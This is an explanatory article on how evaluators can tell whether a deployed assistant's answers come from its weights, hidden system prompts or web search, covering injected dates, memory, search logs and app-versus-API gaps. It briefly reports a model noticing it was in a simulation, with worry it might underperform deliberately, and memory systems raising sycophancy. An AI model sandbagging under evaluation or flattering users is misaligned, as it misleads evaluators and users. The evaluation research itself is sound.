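# Separating parametric knowledge from retrieved knowledge when evaluating deployed assistants

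## The three places an assistant's answer can come from

A deployed assistant is an AI product as the public uses it, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its core is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The company that operates the product adds standing instructions, a search tool, notes saved from earlier conversations and sometimes software that sends different questions to different models. Researchers, regulators and the companies themselves ask these assistants factual questions. Some want to know what the model learned in training, while others want to know how well the finished product serves its users.

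A correct answer can come from three places. The model may have learned the fact in training and stored it in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The search tool may have fetched a page containing the answer. Or the operator may have put the answer in the instructions that precede the user's question, where neither the user nor the tester sees it. Anthropic's lesson for Claude users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, uses much the same division. The wording of an answer often doesn't show where it came from, so a test score may not measure what the tester intended.

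For example, a user might ask Claude Opus 4.6 "Who is the US president?" in November 2026. Anthropic released the model that February and still offers it in its apps. The right answer is Donald Trump, and the model could get it from any of the three places.

### How weights come to hold facts

A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. During training, it predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Giving "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is" reduces the model's error, so the weights tend to store facts that help prediction, along with grammar and style. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes this as lossy compression, in which only some of the information in the training text survives.

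Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers tested recall with sentence templates that the model had not seen used for that person, so memorising sentences did not help. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Their performance then plateaued at the level those statistics allow, and the plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models began to link individual names to individual facts only after the plateau, which the researchers traced to the slow formation of internal pathways that carry information from a person's name to the point where the model must predict the attribute. As soon as the models could recall facts about people in the data, they also began to hallucinate, making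 overconfident predictions about people who were not in it. A specific, fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that the model's weights hold the fact.

How the training text presents a fact also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained on one sentence repeated many times with models trained on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications of the same fact. After repetition alone, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, because the models often came close to the right answer without getting it exactly. Varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. Larger models also hold more knowledge. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), which covers a family of Romanian-first models, the version with 1.5 billion weights got 51.6% of 1,000 four-choice questions right, and the 6-billion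 version got 65.0%.

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it reliably. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses the term "latent knowledge" for facts that a model misses when it always picks the most probable token but produces when its answers are sampled with some randomness. Models also recognize facts more easily than they recall them, as people do. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a correct statement before they could produce the answer unaided. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, the models switched to producing it but continued to confirm both the old and new answers.

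Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights, also called parameters, when the prompt contains nothing relevant. Given the findings on recall and recognition, how much of it a tester finds will depend partly on how the tester asks.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. It is less precise than the word "cutoff" suggests. Anthropic's *Models overview*, an older page, lists two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its public training text runs through July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) gives May 2025 on its Transparency Hub, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data through August 2025. The distinction between reliable knowledge and training data does not seem to explain this gap, because Anthropic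 dates the public internet text itself to May 2025 in the model's system card, the technical report released with it.

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, before any of the dates for Opus 4.6, so the model's weights very probably contain that fact. They also contain whatever the model learned from four years of text about President Biden.

### The prompt, the context window and hidden context

A model's weights don't change when it answers a question, so anything specific to the conversation has to reach it as text. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write, and it is held in the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and describes it as a "working memory" distinct from the training data. The largest current Claude models have room for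 up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

The user types only part of the text in the context window. Operators open each conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions and information, and may add the date or notes from earlier chats. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming assistant, Anthropic tells users about the system prompt: "Always loaded first. You never see it." Hidden context is text that the operator gives the model but the user or evaluator does not see. A document that the user pastes in also enters the context window, but the user knows it is there.

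For Opus 4.6, the hidden context can contain the answer. The prompt of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) gives the result of the 2024 election, the date of the inauguration and the sentence "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States". It also instructs the model, when asked about current officeholders, to give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that this may be out of date and point to web search. A tester may therefore mistake a caveat caused by the prompt for the model's own caution.

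The model's weights very probably held the fact in this line already. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that without the line, the model denied that Trump was president because of its cutoff date and its knowledge that he had falsely claimed to win in 2020. Willison reports no test of this explanation, but it is at least consistent with what Davidson and colleagues saw, since new text about a fact seldom mentions that the old version is out of date. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

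Published system prompts are only partly useful to the evaluator. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic uses the published version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Updates to these prompts also do not apply to the API, which developers use to send text to the model directly.

### How a search tool works

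Retrieved knowledge is text that a search or file tool fetches during the conversation and places where the model can read it. A language model cannot open a web page by itself. It can only write text, and the surrounding software acts on some of that text. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool* includes a sample exchange about the birth date of Claude Shannon, the mathematician, which goes through these steps:

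1. The developer sends the question together with a definition of the search tool.
2. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request that contains a query. Here the query is "claude shannon birth date".
3. Anthropic's software runs the search and gets back a Wikipedia page.
4. The software places the result in the context window, and the model carries on writing with that text in front of it. It may issue further queries at this point.
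5. The model writes its answer, with a citation that links to the page and quotes up to 150 characters of it.

The tool log is the record of these calls and results. In newer versions of the tool, the model also writes code in step 4 to filter the results before they enter the context window, so the text the model reads can differ from the page the search returned.

An assistant with search turned on doesn't always use it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude searches for information that is recent or likely to change, and answers directly from stable knowledge such as established facts and mathematics. Who holds the presidency is an established fact that also changes, so Claude might search for it or answer from memory. Developers can use the system prompt to make searching more or less likely.

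Developers can also shift the balance between stored and retrieved knowledge much earlier, in training. Retrieval is attractive partly because facts held in weights are expensive to update and hard to trace to a source (*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, 2026). *Search From the Start* (2026) trained a model from the pretraining stage onwards to fill gaps in its knowledge by searching. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and replaces the names of people, places and events in the training text with placeholders, so that the model has no names to attach facts to. Ordinary assistants are not trained in these ways, and their weights and search results contain much of the same information.

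### Available, supporting, causing

What Opus 4.6 has to draw on for the president question depends on where the tester asks it.

| Setting | Weights | Hidden context | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, with no instructions or tools added | Very probably hold the answer | None | None |
| Claude app, search off, published prompt | Very probably hold the answer | States the answer | None |
| Claude app, search on | Very probably hold the answer | Unknown, since Anthropic does not publish this prompt | Can supply the answer if the model issues a query |

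The table covers only availability, which is whether the model could have drawn on a source. A source supports an answer if a reader who checked it would find the answer there, and causes an answer if the model relied on it to produce that answer. Source attribution means finding the cause, but people often attempt it with evidence that shows only availability or support.

In the app with search off, the system prompt supports the answer "Donald Trump", but the model could have produced the name from its weights alone. To test whether the prompt was the cause, a tester could delete its sentence about Trump and ask again. If the model still gives the right name, its weights are enough without that sentence, but this doesn't show which source the model used when it had both.

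Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) name this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. Builders of search-based systems commonly assume that an answer consistent with a document came from that document. This assumption fails when the document overlaps with the training data, because reading and recall can then produce the same text. Yu and colleagues also point out that a text's presence in the training data makes recall possible but doesn't guarantee it.

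Even in the Shannon example, the source of one fact is unclear. The sample answer gives his birth date and says he was born in Petoskey, Michigan. The quoted passage contains the date but is cut off at the length limit before any mention of a birthplace. The model may well have got Petoskey from the rest of the Wikipedia page, or from its weights, given how much people have written about Shannon. The developer cannot check what the model read, because the full text of the result is returned encrypted.

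An answer often comes from more than one of these places. Suppose that Opus 4.6, with search on, issues the query "President Trump November 2026". The name in the query came from somewhere other than the search, most likely the weights, and the results then confirm it. The log shows a search, a supporting page and a citation, even though the search only checked a guess. The search could still have mattered, since a page reporting a new president might have changed the answer. In other cases, a page supplies a name that the model could recognise but not produce from its weights alone. The model may also infer the answer by combining today's date, given in the prompt, with the January 2025 inauguration and the length of a presidential term, both recalled from the weights.

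### Testing a model and testing a product

How much the source of an answer matters depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure what the model's weights can do under stated conditions or what a user gets from the product, with the system prompt, tools and everything else in place.

A model can score quite differently on its own than in a deployed product. Anthropic scores its models on political even-handedness, which means giving requests from opposite political sides answers of similar depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% through the API with no added instructions and 95.7% on claude.ai, where it has a system prompt. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 97.9% and 99.0%. The claude.ai scores alone would show an improvement of 3.3 points, compared with 11.7 through the API. Anthropic also tests factual recall on the model alone, using questions on 41 subjects that it must answer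 without looking anything up online.

When testing a model, the validity of the measurement depends on where the answer came from. If the aim is to find out what Opus 4.6 learned by its cutoff, a correct answer of "Donald Trump" should not count if the model got it from the system prompt. A product tester can count it, because a user who wants to know who is president has no reason to care which part of the system supplied the name. If most users have search on, turning it off to isolate the weights would be a mistake in a product test.

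Product testers still have some reason to know where a right answer came from, because the source affects how long the answer will stay right. If the presidency changed hands tomorrow, Opus 4.6 would still tend to answer "Trump" from its weights, and the published prompt would still name him until somebody at Anthropic edited it. A chat with search on could give the new president's name the same day, if the model ran a search.

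## What the product adds to the prompt unseen

Besides the operator's block of instructions, a consumer assistant's prompt may include today's date, the user's location, notes from earlier chats, reminders that the operator inserts partway through a conversation, and descriptions of tools that load only on demand. The facts in this text can supply an answer missing from the weights, and the instructions can stop the model from giving an answer that it learned in training.

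### System prompts and what companies disclose

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's system prompts than about any other lab's. The company's archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison wrote in April 2026 that no other major lab published the prompts for its chat products, although xAI had posted prompts for its Grok assistant on GitHub in 2025. Anthropic's archive omits the prompts for chats with search on, so someone who tests Claude that way can't read the instructions Claude received. It also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, which Willison obtained by asking Claude for them.

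OpenAI mainly publishes rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and is its main means of transparency about them. It also promises further disclosure when OpenAI changes a model's behaviour significantly, for example through system messages. *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. These promises limit what a hidden prompt may do, but they don't help a tester find out whether the prompt contains the answer to a particular question.

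*Position is Power* (2025), a study of how system prompts introduce bias, concludes that audits should cover system prompts as well as training data and outputs. For most products, researchers have to rely on leaked prompts to do this. *AISPA* (2026) audited leaked prompts from public GitHub repositories and checked them by comparing copies of the same product's prompt across repositories. The copies overlapped heavily, which is some evidence that they are accurate, though the repositories' maintainers may copy from one another. A leaked prompt also shows only what the product used at the time of the leak, and the sample may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract.

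### Instructions that hide knowledge

Suppose a parent asks the Claude app, with search off, how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms. In the Opus 4.6 prompt of 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells the model to find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy if web search is available. If search is unavailable or the label can't be found, the model "doesn't give a number from memory" and refers the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

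A tester might use this question to find out whether Opus 4.6 knows the dose. If the model follows its instructions, it will give no number, whatever its weights contain about children's medicines, so the test would measure the effect of the instruction. Turning search on wouldn't help if the unpublished prompt has the same rule, because a correct dose would then come from a label rather than from the weights.

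The rule applies only when the user says the medicine is for a child and the user is not a healthcare professional asking for work. A tester who poses as a pharmacist might therefore get a dose that a parent would not, and might wrongly conclude that the professional wording helped the model remember. The API is better for testing what the weights hold, because it doesn't include this prompt. For a study of what parents get from the app, the refusal is the correct result to record.

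Hidden text can also mislead a model about how much it knows. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that GPT-5.4 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and cited its system prompt, even though the developer was using the API. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. The model would not reliably state later facts, but another developer in the thread had got it to give news from as late as June 2025 without search. A tester who looked for the cutoff by asking about later and later events could have placed it more than a year too early.

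OpenAI supplied a cutoff to make the model more accurate. When developers noticed a similar sentence in GPT-4o mini's system message, an OpenAI employee explained in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* that the model was more likely to get the past year's events wrong without it. Removing the sentence to get a "cleaner" test could therefore lower the score.

### The current date

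Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.6 contains a slot that the app fills with the current date and time. The date lets the model work out someone's current age, for example. A tester who runs the same test on Monday and Tuesday therefore sends two different prompts.

The date in the system prompt changes results even when the questions have nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, changing only that date, through every day of 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on school mathematics. Because these figures compare the extremes of a whole year, a tester who repeats a test once should usually see a smaller change. But even moving the date from 26 to 27 June reordered the top five models on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test.

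The researchers found no reliably good date. A date that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's. They also tried rewording the system prompt for one model, and this changed its accuracy about as much as changing the date did. The date therefore seems to act as a small disturbance rather than as useful information. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.1, a closed model whose prompt includes a date added by OpenAI. Its scores varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025, although two runs on the same day always gave the same score.

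In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found that a median of 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong when the date changed from one plausible value to another. Some of these switches cancel out in the total, so the overall score can stay steady while individual answers change. Changing the date also stopped 15 to 32% of the jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) that the researchers had reproduced on one small Llama model. None of the eleven evaluation software packages they audited set a fixed date.

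These results also make it harder to tell where an answer came from. If a tester deletes a sentence from the system prompt and a right answer turns wrong, that result on a single question is weak evidence that the sentence supplied the fact, because an irrelevant edit can have the same effect. The tester should also make some irrelevant edits and see how often the answer changes.

### GPT-5 and the date that developers didn't send

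Even developers who use an API may not see the whole prompt. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) showed this for GPT-5 with two queries in August 2025. Willison first sent "current date" with no system prompt, and the model correctly replied "2025-08-15". GPT-5 could not have learned that day's date in training, so the date must have come from text that OpenAI had added. He then repeated the query with his own system prompt, "speak french", and got the same date in French, which showed that his system prompt had not replaced OpenAI's text.

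The added date caused trouble for Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses. It starts its simulations on a fixed future date so that it can run the same test on later models. In one run, GPT-5 mini wrote in its reasoning that the simulation's date of 10 August 2026 conflicted with its system date of 17 September 2025, and considered asking whether to simulate from the later date. Elsewhere in its reasoning, it remarked that the simulation seemed simplified. Andon Labs worried that a model that knows it is in a simulation may behave differently, for example by deliberately underperforming. The date was an obvious clue, though the reasoning doesn't show whether the model would have become suspicious without it.

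Andon Labs asked for a way to override the date. An OpenAI employee replied that the API team mostly favoured the idea but had higher priorities. Overriding the date has since become easier with some models. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a February 2026 test in which a developer told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models followed the instruction, but GPT-5 mini kept using the injected date of 12 February.

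Attaching a search tool can bring the problem back. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a test of GPT-5.6 Luna by a developer working on Bogotá time. Without tools, the model used the date in the developer's system message. With OpenAI's web search tool attached but not used, the model gave the next day's date, because it was already past midnight in UTC. The developer tried stronger wording, an explicit time zone and the tool's location setting, but none worked.

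OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* states that the model already has the current UTC date, so developers can drop it from their prompts. *Using GPT-5.6* doesn't include this advice. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no setting that removes or replaces the injected date in its entries from June to early November 2026. In October, OpenAI added an experimental option to its Agents API that gives the model reminders of the current time, which is off by default. Developers can thus often set the date by instruction when no search tool is attached, but they have no documented setting for doing so.

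### Location, memories and past chats

An assistant may learn the user's location from a tool or a setting. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.6 lists location among the kinds of data a tool might provide, and OpenAI lets developers pass an approximate location to its search tool. A user in the app may not know whether the model has their location. Having it affects any question whose right answer depends on the country, such as which number to call in an emergency. An assistant that knows the tester is in Berlin can answer "112" where the same model in the API might answer "911". If the answer key assumes an American user, the assistant that knows the tester's location will score lower.

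Memory features carry information from one chat to another, either by adding short notes about the user to the prompt or by letting the assistant search old conversations. The Claude app has a setting for each. Users can turn these features off, but someone who later reads a transcript may not know which notes were in the prompt. Even in a new chat, memory can raise a score if the tester has discussed the test questions in an earlier chat and the assistant retrieves the answers.

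Text the product adds to the prompt can also lower a score. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested models on factual questions with and without a natural-sounding user memory that pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell for all three models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped the most, from 56.1% to 40.2%, even though the facts in its weights were the same in both conditions. The benchmark used deliberately misleading memories, so an ordinary user's memories would probably lower accuracy less.

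The way a memory system stores information can add to the problem. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which users voice plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. They compared models that had these conversations in the context window with models that used one of three memory systems. The memory systems increased the rate of sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, by up to 40%. The researchers mainly attribute this to the step that condenses a conversation into notes, because it tends to keep the user's misconception and lose the context that corrected it.

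Stored notes may particularly skew results for expert testers. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where the notes describe the user as an expert and record the user's opinions. Some models defer to these opinions even when the opinions are clearly wrong. A doctor who checks an assistant's medical answers from a personal account may therefore get different answers than a patient would, and the assistant may agree with the doctor too readily.

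### Reminders and tools that load on demand

Anthropic can also add text after a conversation has started. Its published prompt for Opus 4.6 names six reminders and warnings but doesn't give their wording. Anthropic may send them when a classifier (a program that flags certain kinds of message) fires or another condition is met. They include a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations, which Anthropic appends to the user's message. If a tester asks fifty questions in one chat, the assistant may therefore answer the last ten under different instructions from the first ten. A question about computer security might also trigger a warning that a similar question about plumbing does not, which would make the two hard to compare.

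Text that a product inserts into the prompt can mislead a model about where its documents came from. In *TO OPENAI*, an August 2025 forum post, a developer complained that OpenAI's file search tool inserts text saying the user uploaded the files, even when the developer supplied them. If the assistant then thanks the user for "your document", the error comes from that inserted text.

Tool descriptions can also enter the prompt late. A model needs a tool's description to call it, but descriptions take up room in the context window, so operators can hold them back and give the model a tool for finding other tools. Anthropic instructs Opus 4.6 to run such a search before saying it lacks access to the user's location, memory, calendar or past conversations. If the model skips the search in one run and performs it in the next, the same question can get "I don't have access to that" the first time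 and a correct answer the second.

The assistant's tools can also undermine a test meant to run without retrieval. When Willison asked Claude to list its tools in April 2026, it named 23, including web search and tools for sports data, weather, places and past conversations. A tester who turns off web search should check whether the others are still available, since a sports tool could supply last night's score.

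### How far the app and the API differ

Most of the public uses assistants through an app, but evaluators mostly test through the API because sending thousands of questions through an app is slow. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to each app and to its closest match in the API, five times each. They used new accounts and fresh browser profiles, turned memory off, and submitted the paired questions within seconds of each other. They disabled the tools in ChatGPT and Claude but could not turn off Gemini's search, so they asked the model not to use it.

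Models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the chat products. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Ordinary users often leave memory and search on, so the gap for them could be larger or smaller.

Hidden system prompts might explain the gap, so Wang and colleagues added prompts that circulate online to their API requests. They also varied the randomness of the sampling and the amount of reasoning. These changes sometimes affected behaviour but did not reliably close the gap. The real system prompts could still be a cause, because the circulated ones may be incomplete or out of date. The app may also run a different version of the model, and companies generally don't reveal which version produced each response. Sometimes the app runs a different model altogether. According to Anthropic's *Prompt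 sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), its safeguards redirect some Claude Fable users' queries to the less capable Opus 5, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Wang and colleagues stress that whether the API or the app does better, and by how much, depends on the system and the benchmark. Safety behaviour can differ too. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements more conservatively than their APIs. A knowledge test that counts refusals as wrong answers would make the web versions appear to know less. On health questions, *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes the difference between chatbot and API as largely untested, and notes that researchers can't fully reproduce the chatbot's settings through the API.

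Testing an app and its API at different times can create a false difference between them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to test how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to disordered and conspiratorial thinking. It found large differences between the chat interface and the API, but it also found that GPT-5's behaviour in the API reversed completely between August and October. Anyone who had tested the app in one month and the API in the other could have mistaken that change for an effect of the app.

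### Looking for hidden context

An evaluator who can't read the hidden context can ask for a fact that only the hidden context could supply. Today's date works well, because the model can't have learned it in training and the evaluator can ask again the next day to rule out a lucky guess. Another option is to ask Opus 5 about the US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June 2026, which Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 describes. According to the prompt, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice" because they came after its training cutoff. If Opus 5 can describe the suspension with search off and no memory of earlier chats, the prompt is very probably the source.

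Asking a model to recite its instructions is less reliable, because it may invent plausible ones. GPT-5 resisted such requests, but the developer Tommy Hughes extracted text that included a setting called "oververbosity" with a value of 3. Willison then asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity settings", and it answered "about 3/10". This matches the extracted text, but Willison had supplied the unusual word, and a model that gives concise answers could easily guess a low number. A model that reveals no added instructions may still have them. Opus 4.6 is instructed to mention the election result only when it is relevant, and a model given two dates may follow the developer's without mentioning the other.

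Comparing the app's answers with the API's can reveal additions to the prompt that asking the model would never reveal. But a difference may instead come from the model version, the routing or a content filter. The comparison also misses any hidden text that both add. For instance, if ChatGPT and the GPT-5 API both added the date to the prompt in August 2025, comparing their answers would not have exposed it.

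Companies charge for API use by the token, so a developer who is billed for more input tokens than they sent can tell that the company added something. In the test of GPT-5.6 Luna, the same request used 61 input tokens without the search tool and 4,497 with it, although the model never searched. The count doesn't reveal what the extra text contains, though most of it probably explains how to use the tool. A normal count doesn't rule out hidden text either, because a company could choose not to bill for what it adds.

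A tester can check whether memory affects the answers by repeating the questions from a fresh account. A single changed answer is weak evidence, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the company may be testing different versions on different accounts. Repeating the questions several times on each account makes the comparison more informative. A fresh account still receives whatever the operator adds to every user's prompt, and if the tester stays on the same network, the app may infer the same location for both accounts.

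## When assistants search and what the logs record

Search is the easiest of the three sources to observe because it is recorded in the tool log. An evaluator with a complete log may be able to separate answers that followed a search from answers that didn't, but operators differ in how much of the log they share.

### Who decides to search

Some apps let users turn search off, and developers decide whether to attach a search tool. When they attach one, OpenAI lets them either require a search or let the model choose whether to search. In OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, the search model searches the web before every answer, so the same question could trigger a search there but not in the newer interface. Google lets Gemini choose whether to search by assessing whether a search could improve the answer.

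Consumer apps may also have a router, software that examines a question and its context and selects the model or tools to handle it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a report by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, AI companies don't disclose how this routing works, and it probably changes constantly. In one example from the report, a spokesperson for Perplexity, an AI search company, told Wired that the company's system had flagged one of the magazine's questions as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it, so the answer may have been based on stale data.

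Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, which for its version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center disputed Wired's explanation because OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

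That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one answer from each day. There was also much more coverage of the raid online by 5 January, and OpenAI may have adjusted its routing by then. Even if nothing had changed, the model could have searched in one run and not in the next. Only a log of the first answer could show whether ChatGPT skipped the search or ran one and found nothing useful.

The operator's instructions and the model's own tendencies both affect how often an assistant searches. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by sending the same 1,000 user prompts to three OpenAI models through the API. They gave each model search instructions from the other two models' system prompts, which people had extracted and posted online. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's.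 GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. In these comparisons, the choice of model affected search frequency more than the instructions did.

The differences between companies were even larger. On the same 1,000 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash searched 584 times, Grok-4.3 766 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 825 times. If an evaluator gives GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions with search on, GPT-5.3-chat will answer most of them without retrieval, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 will use retrieval for most. A difference in their scores may therefore be weak evidence of what either model learned in training.

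### How reliably they search when they need to

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested whether two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, search when their weights can't contain the answer. The test had 288 questions about the present, such as who currently runs a particular company, and every answer had changed after both models' cutoffs. Kale checked that the new answer appeared in the first one or two Google results. The models could search up to twice per question, but the prompt didn't encourage them to.

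GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of these questions and answered 68.4% of them correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 91.0% and answered 60.8% of them correctly. Every answer given without a search was wrong, as the design intended, but these made up only 36 of GPT-5-mini's about 91 errors and 26 of Claude's about 113. Most errors came after a search, and Kale attributes these mainly to poorly written queries.

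Kale also asked 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, which the models could in principle have learned in training. The models searched nearly as often for these as for the questions about the present. GPT-5-mini averaged 1.08 searches per older question and 1.22 per current one, and Claude averaged 0.94 for both. A tester who leaves search on can't assume that an answer about an old fact came from the weights.

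Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a similar check before the 2026 US midterm elections. The check used more than 200 questions about candidates, voting procedures, dates and key races, each in three variations. With search available, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. Anthropic concludes that users asking about the midterms "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". But Opus 4.7 answered about one question in twelve without searching, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the answers were right. It also doesn't break the results down by wording, although the three variations would have made that possible.

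The questions in these tests call for a search, but ordinary conversations often don't. Amani and colleagues also analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four assistants. ChatGPT searched in 6.1% of its turns (a turn is one user message and the reply), Grok in 5.6%, DeepSeek in 4.8% and Claude in 2.6%. Claude searched least here, although it had searched most in the API test. The users of each app asked different things, the donated conversations include older models that searched less, and the API test used only the first message of each conversation. A search rate measured through the API is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the app.

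In the donated conversations, the share of prompts that led to a search rose over time on all four platforms. For ChatGPT it rose in every topic, though travel questions triggered searches more often than health questions. A test from 2025 may therefore have measured the model's memory on questions that the same product now answers by searching.

### Pages missing from the logs

The best-known figures on skipped searches, from spring 2025, appear in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed about 14,000 answers from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and compare the results. All the models received the questions through their APIs and had search available. The logs recorded no site visits for 34% of Gemini's answers (817 of 2,394) and 24% of GPT-4o's (1,242 of 5,272). For Sonar, Perplexity's search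 model, the share was 2%.

Strauss and colleagues doubt that OpenAI's logs are complete. The median GPT-4o answer had two logged pages and two citations, whereas the median Sonar answer had ten logged pages and five citations. They suspect that OpenAI disclosed only the pages GPT-4o cited and left out others it had read. As evidence, they note that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from the log. In limited testing of OpenAI's own interface, they also saw far more site visits.

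None of this is conclusive. The model could have recalled the missing 7% of addresses from its weights, as Strauss and colleagues acknowledge, and the interface may have run a different search system from the API. Still, search results usually include some useless pages, so a log of everything the model read would be unlikely to match the cited pages almost perfectly.

If GPT-4o's logs list only the pages it cited, they would be empty whenever it cited nothing, even if it had searched. The counts fit this explanation, since 1,242 GPT-4o answers had no logged visits and 1,309 had no citations. The 24% figure for GPT-4o would then be an upper limit on the share of answers it wrote without searching. Gemini's 34% is less open to this objection. 92% of Gemini's answers had no citations, but only 34% had no logged visits, so its logs must include pages it didn't cite.

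More recent logs from OpenAI look different. When GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of Amani and colleagues' prompts, the API returned 4,940 addresses, or about 35 per prompt, and the answers cited fewer than four each. This makes it more credible that OpenAI trimmed the earlier logs, but doesn't prove it, because the models and prompts differ from those of 2025. In the donated conversations, about 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited were missing from its recorded search results. Amani and colleagues attribute these citations to the model's memory, but an incomplete log would produce the same mismatch.

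### What the APIs return

The documentation of the three companies, as it stood in October and November 2026, describes the following records of a web search.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Usually, but not always | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses of results | All, if the developer asks for them | Yes, with title and date of last update | Only cited pages in the sample response |
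| Text of the results | No field for it | Encrypted | None in the sample response |
| Citations | Address, title and position in the answer | Address, title and up to 150 characters of the source | Address, title and position in the answer |
| Number of searches | Can be counted from the search calls | Stated in the usage record | Can be counted from the queries |

OpenAI's documentation describes its list of sources, which developers must request, as "the complete list of URLs the model consulted". If that description is accurate, the list addresses the problem that Strauss and colleagues raised. It also labels data from OpenAI's sports, weather and finance feeds, which a tester might otherwise overlook. For its reasoning models, OpenAI also distinguishes between running a search, opening a page and looking for words within a page, so an evaluator can tell whether the model opened a page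 or saw it only in the search results.

Anthropic encrypts its search results, and developers have to send them back unchanged with the next message so that Claude can read them again. Anthropic's separate *Web fetch tool*, which opens a particular page or PDF, gives the developer the full text and the time of retrieval. An evaluator can use it to check exactly what a fetched page contained.

Claude may still not have read all of that text, because in newer versions it can filter fetched pages with code, as it does search results. Anthropic also lets developers omit searches run from such code, and their results, from the API's response. This saves space, but someone who later receives only the saved responses could mistake an answer that used search for one that didn't. The API includes these searches by default.

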